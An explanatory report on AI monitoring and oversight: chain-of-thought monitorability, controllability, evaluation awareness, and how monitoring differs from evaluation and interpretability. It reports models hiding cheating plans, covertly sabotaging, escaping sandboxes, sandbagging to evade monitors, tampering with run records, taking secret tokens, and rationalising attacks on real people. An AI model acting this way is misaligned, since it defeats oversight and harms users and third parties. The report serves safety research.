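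The gap largely closed in three of the test environments, including the impossible coding tasks, when OpenAI compared reasoning of similar, longer lengths. It remained in two others, one of which tests whether a patient's stated opinion sways the model's answer to a health question. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning cited grounds that looked independent of the patient, so it contained no sign of the influence for the monitor to detect.

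Astra was easier than Sol to monitor from actions alone. In two environments this was a real improvement, because Astra's final answers more often cited the influence being tested. In a third, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and Astra scored better because it hid them less skilfully. When the monitor saw everything, Astra was generally harder to monitor than Sol.

A company that uses Astra can recover some, but not all, of the lost monitorability by paying for more reasoning. When OpenAI asked Astra to escape a sandbox covertly, monitors that read its reasoning caught it more often at higher reasoning settings, because it sometimes mentioned what it was doing when it had more room to write. In the honeypot test, however, some attacks contained no reasoning even at the highest settings. Shorter reasoning is cheaper and faster, so every developer has a commercial reason to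 reduce it.

### Rewards that touch the reasoning

The most direct way to make an agent's reasoning harder to monitor is to reward or punish the agent for what that reasoning contains. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reasoning model on coding tasks and penalised it when a monitor found a plan to cheat in its reasoning. The model cheated less at first, but with further training it learned to cheat without writing down the plan, so the monitor could no longer detect the cheating.

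Many developers now try to avoid applying such rewards to the chain of thought, but this takes care. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several models during reinforcement learning, including GPT-5.3 mini and GPT-5.4 mini but not GPT-5.5. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough of this pressure would damage monitorability, and it kept its policy of avoiding it.

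The two results are compatible. Baker's team kept penalising the evidence their monitor needed until the model adapted. An accidental grader may have applied much weaker pressure, or pressure on something unrelated to misconduct.

Some developers may train the reasoning on purpose. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of process supervision, which rewards a model for good reasoning steps as well as good answers, and so makes the chain of thought less independent as evidence of how the model reasons.

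### OpenAI's two proxies

On 10 November 2026 OpenAI published a study of how training had changed between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. The researchers used two proxies for the risk to monitoring. One was no-CoT capability, or how well a model performs without a chain of thought, which bears on whether it needs to write out its reasoning. The other was CoT controllability, or how often a model can change its chain of thought as instructed while still doing the task. The Russian business magazine Инк reports that newer models were increasingly able to solve hard problems without recording their steps in detail. The researchers attributed the loss of transparency to architecture, training methods and efforts to save computing, as well as to greater ability.

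That attribution matters because developers control only some of these causes in the short run. A company can hardly avoid making its next model more capable, but it chooses the architecture and how much to cut back on reasoning.

The researchers treat both proxies, control over reasoning and no-CoT capability, as indirect. A model that can rewrite its reasoning on request may never do so to deceive anyone, and in some of their tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors. Similarly, a model that can solve a half-hour problem without a chain of thought may still write out its reasoning most of the time, which helps a monitor.

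The proxies are useful mainly as early warnings, because researchers can measure them in any model before it does anything wrong. The study concludes that developers should check actions, results and internal processes alongside the text. This conclusion doesn't depend on how well either proxy predicts evasion.

### Control over the chain of thought

The standard test of controllability, CoT-Control, came out in March 2026. Each of its more than 13,000 tasks combines a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding a certain word. The score is the share of reasoning texts that follow the instruction.

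The first results were low. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* takes its figures from the paper and gives a range from 0.1% for DeepSeek R1 to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with most models under 10%. OpenAI's summary and Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* both put the top of the range at 15.4%. The lower figure probably excludes Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about a year old, because OpenAI's summary covers only "current" frontier models.

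The models understood the instructions, since they complied between 37.8% and 69.3% of the time when the same kind of instruction applied to their final answers. When GPT-5.2 was told to avoid the word "XOR", it used the word, noted in its reasoning that it had done so, and then used it four more times. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores by at most four percentage points.

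OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk at that time, but said it did not know why the scores were low or whether they would stay low as models improved.

Models' control over their reasoning rose within six months. Among chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 Thinking complied with 1.7% of instructions about its reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol with 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra with 60.9%. OpenAI measured this on question-answering tasks from three benchmarks, and found the increase in each benchmark and for all eight types of instruction. Astra's control over its reasoning is now within the range of the March models' control over their final answers.

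In one example, OpenAI asks the three models to alternate capital and small letters throughout their reasoning on a physics problem. All three chose the right answer, but only Astra followed the formatting instruction, starting from the first word. GPT-5.5 spent much of its reasoning on whether to follow the instruction and ultimately did not. GPT-5.6 Sol switched mostly to symbols but still failed to follow it.

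OpenAI compared texts of similar length because longer reasoning is harder to control and Astra writes less than its predecessors. Matching length removes the most obvious distortion but perhaps not all of it, since a weaker model may write 1,000 tokens on an easier problem than Astra would. The older figure of 0.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking is for reasoning of 10,000 characters, very roughly 2,500 tokens, so it is not comparable with any of the three. UK AISI ran a separate test and also found a large rise, from 48% for Sol to 93% for Astra. Both organisations found that control weakened as reasoning grew longer.

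### Which monitors Astra could evade

Controllability matters more if a model can use it against a real monitor. To test whether Astra could, OpenAI instructed it to misbehave covertly in several settings and removed those instructions from the record the monitors saw.

| What OpenAI told Astra to do | Monitor that read only the reasoning | Monitor that read the whole trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage a copy of OpenAI's internal services | Astra evaded it much more often than Sol did | A monitor built for the test missed almost nothing; the production system did not always page the security team |
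| Escape a sandbox and disable a monitoring process | Astra sometimes evaded it, mostly at low reasoning settings | Caught every case |
| Do badly on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and avoid detection | Caught under 11% of the spoiled answers, against nearly 100% for Sol | The first layer of the production system caught almost none |
| Do badly on programming tasks, and avoid detection | Caught none | The first layer of the production system caught 2.1% |

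The first two rows support reading actions and reasoning together. Sabotage and escape leave tool calls behind, whatever the agent writes about them. Deliberately poor work is much harder to detect because the only action may be a wrong answer, and honest models give wrong answers too.

Concealment only partly explains the production system's failure on the multiple-choice questions. The system caught almost none of the deliberately wrong answers from either model, even when nobody had told the model to hide anything. In the same test, a monitor that looked specifically for sandbagging in the reasoning did well against Sol. Looking specifically for sandbagging is therefore part of the remedy, but it would not have been enough against Astra, whose reasoning contained too little evidence of it.

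OpenAI also asked Astra to appear easier or harder to monitor in the coding tests. Astra could make itself harder to monitor but apparently not easier. If a model with this ability could tell when it was being tested, it could behave normally in the test and write less elsewhere. The developer's score would then be accurate for the test but too high for everything else.

OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. The maths test supports this, and OpenAI infers that evasion may largely be limited to misconduct that needs little reasoning. This is somewhat reassuring about elaborate plots, but less so about leaking a password or altering a log, which take few steps. All of these tests also measure what a model can do when instructed. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misalignment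 as Sol. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) describes models as possibly getting safer while also getting harder to monitor. The two trends are hard to separate because a model that is harder to monitor will also receive fewer flags.

A stronger monitor may still miss many of an agent's violations. UK AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra review GPT-6 Astra's violations in a security simulation. Exame reports that the monitor missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. METR had earlier found something similar with Mythos 5, whose justifications seem to have persuaded its monitor. The number of records behind UK AISI's comparison is not public, so its precision is unknown, and OpenAI's system card does not explain why the monitor did worse when it saw the reasoning.

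Both models come from the same family and may share blind spots. OpenAI had temporarily asked the Institute to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI models. The Institute said this restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

### The AI Security Institute's forecast and measurements

In May 2026, before Astra's release, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) forecast that the foundations of current oversight would probably erode unless someone intervened. For each source of evidence about a model, the paper set out what oversight relied on, how it might fail and what could preserve it. It recommended that developers track and report any weakening, design systems that people can still oversee, and invest in newer methods as a fallback.

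Writing in a personal capacity, Taylor, the forecast's lead author, called existing oversight "Not great, not terrible". He thought that models that deliberately did bad things could usually be caught through their reasoning or because they admitted it. He considered growing capability the main threat, including the ability to recognise a situation and to do work that people find hard to check.

By December, Taylor and colleagues had measurements from pre-release tests of frontier models. The table combines the December results, as reported in the Chinese technology news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), with the Institute's September findings on Astra.

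| Property | What UK AISI found | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Need for reasoning text | Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without written reasoning; the best earlier model managed about 6 | The times are estimates of difficulty, for mathematics only |
| Control over the reasoning | Recent models were better at leaving out specified content | Control was hard to sustain over tens of thousands of words, and the models were following explicit instructions |
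| Legibility | Astra wrote in a more compressed style than earlier OpenAI models, with more phrases of unclear meaning | Context might explain some of the phrases; the test covered single replies |
| Access to reasoning | Up to 80% of Astra's reasoning summaries were missing on long cyber tasks | This occurred during the Institute's testing and may differ in ordinary use |
| Visibility of actions | Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped a simulated sandbox undetected in 45% of its attempts; earlier models stayed under 15% | The sandbox was the weakest one tested, and the monitor saw only actions |
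| Awareness of being tested | Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs of one test | The figure covers only what the model wrote |

Astra's maths figure was 30.9 minutes in September and about 40 minutes in December, both far ahead of earlier models. A provider can fix the missing summaries without changing the model, which sets them apart from the other problems. Until it does, an outside monitor may have little reasoning to read, even if the model wrote plenty.

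The sandbox result is the most direct evidence that actions, too, are becoming harder to monitor. The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so undetected escapes occurred in about 16% of all runs. Excluding refusals makes sense for estimating what the model could do if it were willing, but not for estimating how often it would try. The Institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off.

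The trend is also uneven. A newer model, known only by the codename DERWENT, escaped undetected in 32% of its attempts, less often than Mythos 5.2 but much more often than the earlier models. Monitors caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. As in Astra's maths test, monitors still catch long, difficult misconduct but increasingly miss misconduct that is short and simple.

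Developers have reported similar changes. 凤凰网科技 notes that Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than the company's earlier models. OpenAI reported that its agents tried to alter records of their own runs and weaken monitoring of internal work. The agents' reasoning remained transparent in those cases, and METR found no evidence that agents had successfully tampered with it. The Institute still considers monitoring useful, particularly when misconduct is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trends will reverse on their own.

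### The dispute over Astra's architecture

Greater ability might explain all of this, in which case a developer could do little except stop improving its models. But critics of OpenAI think a design choice is partly responsible. Forkast, a trade publication, reports that Astra uses recurrent depth and links this to reasoning that is less legible than Sol's.

Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Astra is hard to monitor* that gains in capability explain only part of the decline in monitorability, and that the rest has several possible causes. His larger complaint is about how OpenAI uses chain-of-thought monitoring. The company relies on it for safety, used it to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and bases important claims about Astra's alignment on what monitors found. If Astra's reasoning reveals less, those claims become weaker, even if every monitor works as before.

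The no-CoT results fit the critics' account. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* found that Astra's clearest gains were on tasks that need many steps in sequence, such as puzzles and chains of look-ups. Repeated passes through the same layers should help most on these tasks, but a larger or better-trained model might also improve on them. Separating the causes would require training two otherwise similar models, one with recurrence and one without, and comparing them at equal ability, which only a developer could do at Astra's scale.

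OpenAI's system card attributes most of the decline to shorter and less informative reasoning, and says Astra is less inclined, and has less need, to put its reasoning into words. The November study also lists architecture as one of the causes. OpenAI defends the release on the grounds that most of the worrying results came from tests in which researchers told Astra to evade monitors, that Astra respects security limits more often than Sol, and that OpenAI monitors all its tool use. The company also says that monitoring need not depend on the chain of thought, and that it will not accept further losses "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations.

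This defence is a better answer to whether Astra was safe enough to release than to Mowshowitz. Evidence that Astra respects limits comes partly from monitors, so it cannot fully compensate for doubts about what monitors can detect. This objection applies less to results based on actions. OpenAI's staff seem more concerned than its defence implies. The Stack quotes Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI researcher, as "deeply worried" by the trend, because chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute now". He said OpenAI would look for the causes and try to reverse the trend.

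OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed that developers observe shared limits until a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring exists. The argument for sharing them is that a company that limits itself alone puts itself at a competitive disadvantage. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a developer that forgoes a small gain in capability because it would make the model's reasoning much less legible. If other developers don't observe the same limit, they can still take that gain.

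Deciding what to limit is harder. A ban on recurrent depth would be easy to state, but developers could still reduce monitorability in other ways, such as by training models to reason more briefly. A ceiling on controllability, or on capability without chain-of-thought reasoning, would cover more designs, but OpenAI's researchers regard both as imperfect signs of whether a model can evade a monitor. A minimum score on direct tests of monitoring would address the concern most directly, but a model that can recognise those tests could pass them and still be harder to monitor in use.

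## How monitoring differs from evaluation

In an evaluation, developers run a model on a chosen set of inputs to estimate how it behaves on inputs of that kind. A monitor judges one particular run, either during it or afterwards. For example, an evaluation might show that a model edits the tests in 3% of impossible coding tasks, while a monitor might detect that the online shop's agent edited a test in a particular run. Developers monitor agents as well as evaluate them partly because a model that can recognise an evaluation can pass it and then behave differently in use, a problem that affects every evaluation.

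Monitoring and evaluation usually happen at different times, but timing doesn't define the difference. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* separates them by timing, with developers auditing a model before deployment and monitoring it during use. However, developers also test models after release, and agents can do real damage during a test, as OpenAI's did when they broke into Hugging Face. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, expects a smart misaligned model to cause harm during training or internal evaluations, before any public release.

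| | Evaluation | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the inputs | The evaluator | Users, other software and whatever the agent comes across |
| The right answer | Usually fixed in advance or easy to check | Unknown unless someone investigates |
| How common bad runs are | As common as the evaluator makes them | As rare as they are in use |
| What an error costs | A wrong belief about the model, which affects every later run | A missed incident, or a needless review or stoppage |
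| What decision follows | Whether to release, restrict or retrain the model | Whether to stop, undo or investigate this run |

Evaluators choose the inputs, so they can make rare situations common in a test. OpenAI planted a honeypot next to the hardest hacking tasks it could find. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked it in 55.4% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, while GPT-6 Astra never did. The comparison is evidence of how the two models respond to that honeypot, but the 55.4% figure doesn't estimate how often Sol attacks anything in ordinary work, where such opportunities are rare.

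### Why 1,000 clean tests are not enough

Suppose an agent deletes a customer's data in one run out of 10,000, and each run is independent. An evaluator who tests it 1,000 times has about a 90% chance (0.9999^1,000) of seeing no deletions, and would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. After 1,000 clean runs, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000, which is 30 times the true rate. If the company then runs the agent a million times, it should expect about 100 deletions.

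According to *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), a failure will probably be missing from the tests but appear in use if its probability times the number of tests is far below 1 and its probability times the number of uses is about 1 or more. In the example, these products are 0.1 and 100.

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen et al., 2025) gives a similar example. A company thinks there is a 50% chance that its coding assistant is misaligned, and assumes that a misaligned assistant would write insecure code in one task in 100. If the assistant passes 1,000 tests, the probability that it is misaligned falls below 1 in 20,000. But if a misaligned assistant would write insecure code in one task in 10,000, passing the same tests lowers the probability to only about 47.5%.

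They also question the assumption of a fixed failure rate, because an assistant that can tell tests from real use could write secure code in every test and insecure code afterwards. If a misaligned assistant would certainly do this, the probability that the company's assistant is misaligned stays at 50%, however many tests it passes.

Better statistics can help evaluators estimate how often rare failures occur. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes sampling answers from an unsafe version of a model and reweighting them to estimate how often the real model would give harmful ones. With 500 samples, this can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, using 10 to 20 times fewer samples than running the model repeatedly. But each estimate applies to a single input, which someone has to think of first. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025)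 addresses this by extrapolating from the riskiest inputs in a small sample to those in a much larger one. The forecast can still miss kinds of failure that are absent from the small sample.

Short testing periods make this problem worse. Some outside testers told Axios that they now get days with a model instead of weeks, and often share a connection that limits how many requests they can make.

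A monitor that reads all million runs will encounter the 100 deletions, but it has to distinguish them from the good runs. Unless it blocks actions in advance, it will also find the deletions too late to save the data. Developers therefore use what monitors and users find to improve their tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that employees' use of a long-running model exposed failures that pre-deployment evaluations had missed. The company paused access, built new evaluations from those failures and added monitoring of whole trajectories before restoring limited access.

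### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, explains that this can distort results because the model may deliberately do badly in a test of dangerous capabilities, or behave better in a test of its tendencies than it would in use.

The simplest way to measure how well models can tell evaluations from real use is to ask them. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts from a collection of 413 evaluations and 333 real uses, and asked up to five questions about each one, such as whether a subtly wrong answer would hurt anyone. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. The newest model scored highest in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

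These scores partly reflect writing style. In a separate comparison, all the models judged transcripts written by Claude models to be more like real use, and which model wrote a transcript explained about 11% of the variation in their judgements. Asking a model about testing may also suggest the idea to it, and nobody has checked whether models answer honestly. Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit on what a model would notice without being asked.

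Counting how often a model mentions a test in its reasoning gives a lower limit on how often it recognizes one, and the two rates can move in opposite directions. O'Brien reports that UK AISI found Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

A good result can be hard to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested, as in Apollo Research's tests of Astra. OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Astra rarely misbehaved, but Apollo, which had only three days to test it, concluded that this was not substantial evidence of either alignment or misalignment. The experts UK AISI interviewed disagreed about whether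 tests that tempt a model to misbehave provide meaningful evidence.

A model that recognises a test may not behave differently. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which only five of 25 models showed a compliance gap above 1%, and another in which awareness that models stated had a limited effect on their behaviour. But Li and colleagues cite experiments where altering the internal signals associated with awareness changed how safely models behaved. Awareness can therefore affect behaviour, though the effect probably varies a lot between models and tests.

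Suspecting a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In UK AISI's simulated hacking exercises, Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes pointed out real flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only when it correctly concluded that nothing was real, the test overstates the danger. But a model that wrongly believes it is in a test can do real damage. UK AISI notes that in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly called parts of a real environment simulated before taking out-of-scope actions.

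### What an agent may do when it notices a monitor

Monitoring real use avoids much of the problem of models recognising tests, because real tasks seldom look like tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify its own trajectories, and it labelled at least 98.9% of those from each kind of conventional evaluation as tests, but only 5.38% of those from real ChatGPT conversations. It relied largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

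An agent doing real work may notice or assume that a monitor is present. If it behaves well for that reason, the monitor's verdict on the run is still correct and the company gets the behaviour it wanted, although the agent may not behave the same way where no monitor is running. The monitor gives the wrong verdict only if the agent misbehaves and hides it. In an evaluation, however, good behaviour that occurs only in tests defeats the purpose of testing.

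Evidence is mixed on whether models hide their reasoning when they know it is monitored. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), telling models that someone was observing their reasoning barely changed how often they acknowledged a hint. They acknowledged the hint in 21.8% of 1,911 trials with the message, 1.1 percentage points more than without the message, and the difference could easily be chance. But in one of its evaluations, OpenAI found that Astra, when told its reasoning was monitored, could shorten that reasoning disproportionately and so occasionally evade the monitor. The first study came out before Astra and concerned hints, so it is weak reassurance about newer models with something to hide. Agents may also know that they are monitored without being told in a message. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announces that the company monitors all of Astra's tool use for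 outside customers, and future models could learn this from their training data.

### Reading transcripts from evaluations

Evaluators increasingly read trajectories as well as counting passes and failures. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) call this log analysis and argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that scores are unreliable without it. An agent may pass because it found the answer online, or fail because of a bug in the grading. It may also pass despite doing something unacceptable. On a benchmark that simulates airline customer service, they found that faulty and ambiguous tasks had made scores for consistent success over five attempts nearly 50% too low.

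Docent, a tool made by the research organisation Transluce, uses language models to search transcripts for particular behaviour. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) used it and, after the evaluations had finished, found a serious flaw in the software around one of the agents. The paper also reports a manual check of a sample of the flagged transcripts, which shows how many of those flags were right but not how many problems Docent missed.

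UK AISI's Inspect is a framework for running evaluations, and the related tool Inspect Scout runs automated scanners over the resulting transcripts. *Transect* (2026) builds on both and places the findings of several scanners on a single timeline, so a reviewer can see how events in a long run relate.

Evaluators who use software to read transcripts are still doing evaluation, even though the software reads them much as a monitor does. They chose the tasks, and they use what they learn to revise a score, a benchmark or their opinion of a model. They are also monitoring a run if they use the software to decide what to do about the run itself, such as whether to stop a test agent that has escaped its sandbox.

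The purpose also affects which errors matter. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of looking for coding agents that delete databases. Such cases are rare, and a person can easily check each one, so the search should aim to miss as few as possible and tolerate false alarms. An evaluator who wants to know how often agents delete databases has to limit both missed cases and false alarms, because either would distort the rate.

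Anthropic's Petri also produces transcripts for people and models to read, but it is purely an evaluation tool because it creates the situations as well. One language model simulates the user and the tools, the model under test responds, and another model judges the result. UK AISI used its own version, Inspect Petri, for Astra's simulated hacking exercises, in which other language models wrote every tool result.

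### Replaying real tasks

A developer can make a test more realistic by taking its tasks from real use. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. It removed the final turn of each conversation and had Astra and Sol write new ones. A language model simulated the tool results and could run code in a reconstructed copy of the employee's workspace. OpenAI's monitor then graded what Astra and Sol had done.

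The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's at severity 3 or above, meaning behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. In one case, an employee had asked for help with duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. The monitor flagged neither model at severity 4, which covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. By the same calculation as before, no flags in 54,218 tasks is compatible with a rate of up to about 1 in 18,000, even if the monitor would have caught every case.

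This is an evaluation, even though it used real tasks and a monitor. OpenAI selected the tasks and gave them to models that had not done the original work. Nobody's files were at risk, and the result was an estimate that could inform a release decision. Because the monitor served as the grader, the estimate would also leave out anything the monitor misses in use.

The realism was good but imperfect. When Sol had to pick the real trajectory from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. But Astra may detect cues that Sol misses. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation in 9.6% of trajectories, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Astra's advantage remained when OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed such awareness, although this could exclude only awareness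 that the models wrote down.

OpenAI can check this kind of forecast after release by running the same graders on real traffic, as Williams and colleagues did for earlier models in ChatGPT. Among behaviours that became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. It was less good at predicting the rates themselves. For GPT-5.4, it was more accurate in only 11 of 20 categories than a baseline that assumed no change. Its worst error was for cases where the model used the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. It forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute the errors mostly to differences between the simulated and real environments, which are harder to avoid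 with agents because tool results depend on the state of other systems.

### "Online evaluation" of live traffic

Companies that sell software for running agents use "evaluation" more broadly. *Transect* notes that two of their products, LangSmith and Langfuse, support both offline experiments and online evaluation. In an offline experiment, a team runs its agent on examples the team has chosen, which is evaluation in the usual sense. In online evaluation, a grader scores live traffic. This is monitoring, because the runs come from real use, with inputs supplied by users and usually no known answer.

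Many teams may monitor only the average score, which makes monitoring resemble evaluation. But the average depends on both the agent and what its users ask for. If it falls from one week to the next, the agent may have become worse, or its users may have started asking for harder things. To find out which, the team would have to run an evaluation comparing the old and new versions of the agent on the same tasks.

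### Evaluations of the monitor

Monitorability suites and tests of monitoring systems are also evaluations, because researchers choose the runs and use the results to decide whether to rely on the monitor or how to change it.

OpenAI did a small test of this kind after pausing access to its long-running model. It reran some of the internal tasks on which the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. OpenAI says that the safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour and that everything they missed was of low severity. In one missed case, the model, without a good reason, logged into its user's other machines and tried to get into other employees' machines. Another reviewer might have rated that as more serious.

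O'Brien considers evaluation awareness much less central to tests of this kind, because they examine the safeguards more than the model's own tendencies. That is true only if the agent tries as hard to evade the monitor in the test as it would in deployment. The monitor is often a language model too, and Li and colleagues found that such models can often tell test transcripts from real ones when asked. A monitor might therefore check test cases more carefully than ordinary traffic, though nobody seems to have measured this.

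## How monitoring differs from interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a model computes its output and which internal quantities carry which information. A monitor only has to judge reliably what the agent did. In the online shop's case, a monitor succeeds if it flags the run in which the agent changed the test, even if nobody learns what happened inside the network. An interpretability researcher would look for the internal state that led to that choice and try to show that altering the state alters the choice.

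| | Monitoring | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Logs of actions, messages and, where available, reasoning text | The model's weights, and its activations on the input in question |
| Typical claim | This run broke the rule | This internal pattern represents a concept and affects the output |
| How researchers check the claim | Error rates on runs they know to be good or bad | Changing the pattern to see whether the output changes as predicted |
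| Who can do it | Anyone with the logs | The developer, or anyone who runs a model with public weights |

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes an interpretability check. When researchers asked Claude for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, it answered 8 without writing the word "spider". The researchers found an internal pattern linked to that word and replaced it with the pattern for "ant", changing nothing else. Claude then answered 6, so the answer depended on the pattern.

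A monitor that catches 95% of data leaks with few false alarms is useful even if nobody knows why it works, although its owner will struggle to predict when it will stop working. A correct explanation of how a model works may also be no help in monitoring it, since knowing how Claude counts legs doesn't help anyone detect whether it leaked a password.

In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues thought that interpretability needed further breakthroughs before it could provide reliable, practical tools for overseeing agents. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, compares the field to neuroscience: researchers can discover small mechanisms inside a model, but no description they can fully understand captures what the model does as a whole.

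### Faithfulness and the hint experiments

A chain of thought is faithful if it accurately describes the model's internal computation. Monitorability requires only that a reader of the text can reach the right verdict. Researchers usually test faithfulness indirectly, with hints like those in OpenAI's intervention evaluations.

If a hint changes the model's answer, researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it. Reasoning that makes no use of the hint is inaccurate because it leaves out something that affected the answer.

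This argument can show that a chain of thought is unfaithful, but not that it is faithful. A chain of thought that mentions the hint may still misdescribe how the model used it, for instance by presenting the hint as only a check on an answer the model had already worked out.

The two models in Anthropic's 2025 experiment usually left out the hints they had used, and the disclosure rate in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) was no better. But Zaman and Srivastava found that a hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them, so some of these failures are gaps in an otherwise informative text.

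Exame also distinguishes between leaving out a hint and inventing a false justification. The difference matters a lot for monitoring because the monitor lacks evidence in the first case and gets false evidence in the second.

Korbak and colleagues also suggest testing whether changing part of a chain of thought changes the final answer. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have used the text to reach it. But the model might instead have detected the change and corrected it.

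*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses a language model to grade each chain of thought for legibility, meaning whether a person could follow it, and coverage, meaning whether it contains all the reasoning needed to produce the output. The grades do not establish what the model computed. The two grades are independent, so reasoning in a language other than the prompt's can score zero for legibility and full marks for coverage. A model that says it guessed on a multiple-choice question also gets full marks for coverage.

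This takes little compute to run on any transcript, and it would detect reasoning that had become terse or garbled. But it can't detect when the model has made up a clear and complete argument after settling on its answer, because that argument would score well on both measures.

### A sentence that is enough, and an argument that misleads

Korbak and colleagues cite an agent that followed an instruction planted on a web page and wrote, "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to." This is a very incomplete account of the computation. It doesn't explain why the model treated a web page as an authority, or how it weighed the instruction against the user's request, but a monitor can stop the payment without that information.

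In an incident that UK AISI identified in August 2026, agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an outside project and created fake accounts to press a human into approving it. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* describes the follow-up, in which researchers gave the model a standard summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. They repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the evaluation.

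The edits did not reduce the rate of attacks. The model either agreed that an attack would be harmful and then attacked, or wrongly concluded that the target was simulated. It never wrongly argued that a simulated target was real. If the model were merely confused, it should have made some errors in both directions, so the pattern suggests that it was finding reasons for something it was going to do anyway. UK AISI calls this motivated reasoning.

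Someone reading a single run would have found a legible argument that nobody could get hurt. To discover that the argument made no difference, the researchers had to change the evidence and run the model again, much as in a hint experiment.

*When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to predict which case applies. It distinguishes text that a model needs to reach its answer (computation) from text about an answer it could have reached without that text (rationalisation). Hint experiments mostly produce rationalisation, because a hint gives the answer away and the model can use it without writing anything.

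To test the distinction, researchers repeated earlier experiments with harder versions of the bad behaviour, so that the model had to work through it in writing. The written reasoning then exposed what the model was doing. When the researchers tried to get models to evade the monitor, the models could learn to obscure their intentions, but only with a lot of help, such as detailed strategies written by people or repeated optimisation against the monitor.

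OpenAI's hidden maths test of GPT-6 Astra supported the link with difficulty. The evidence for the finding about help is now weaker, because Astra shortened its reasoning after a message that only mentioned a monitor. Even when a task is hard, some sentences in the transcript may not be trustworthy. Planning an attack on a software project takes many written steps, but deciding that the target is imaginary takes very few, and Mythos 5's text was misleading about that decision.

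### Activation probes

An activation probe reads the inside of a model, as interpretability does, but it returns a verdict like any other monitor. Suppose a developer wants to know when an agent is deceiving its user. The developer collects a few thousand transcripts labelled honest or deceptive, runs the model over them, and saves the activations from one middle layer. For each token these form a list of numbers, *h*, perhaps 8,192 of them. The developer then fits a list of weights, *w*, and a constant, *b*, in the formula

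score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

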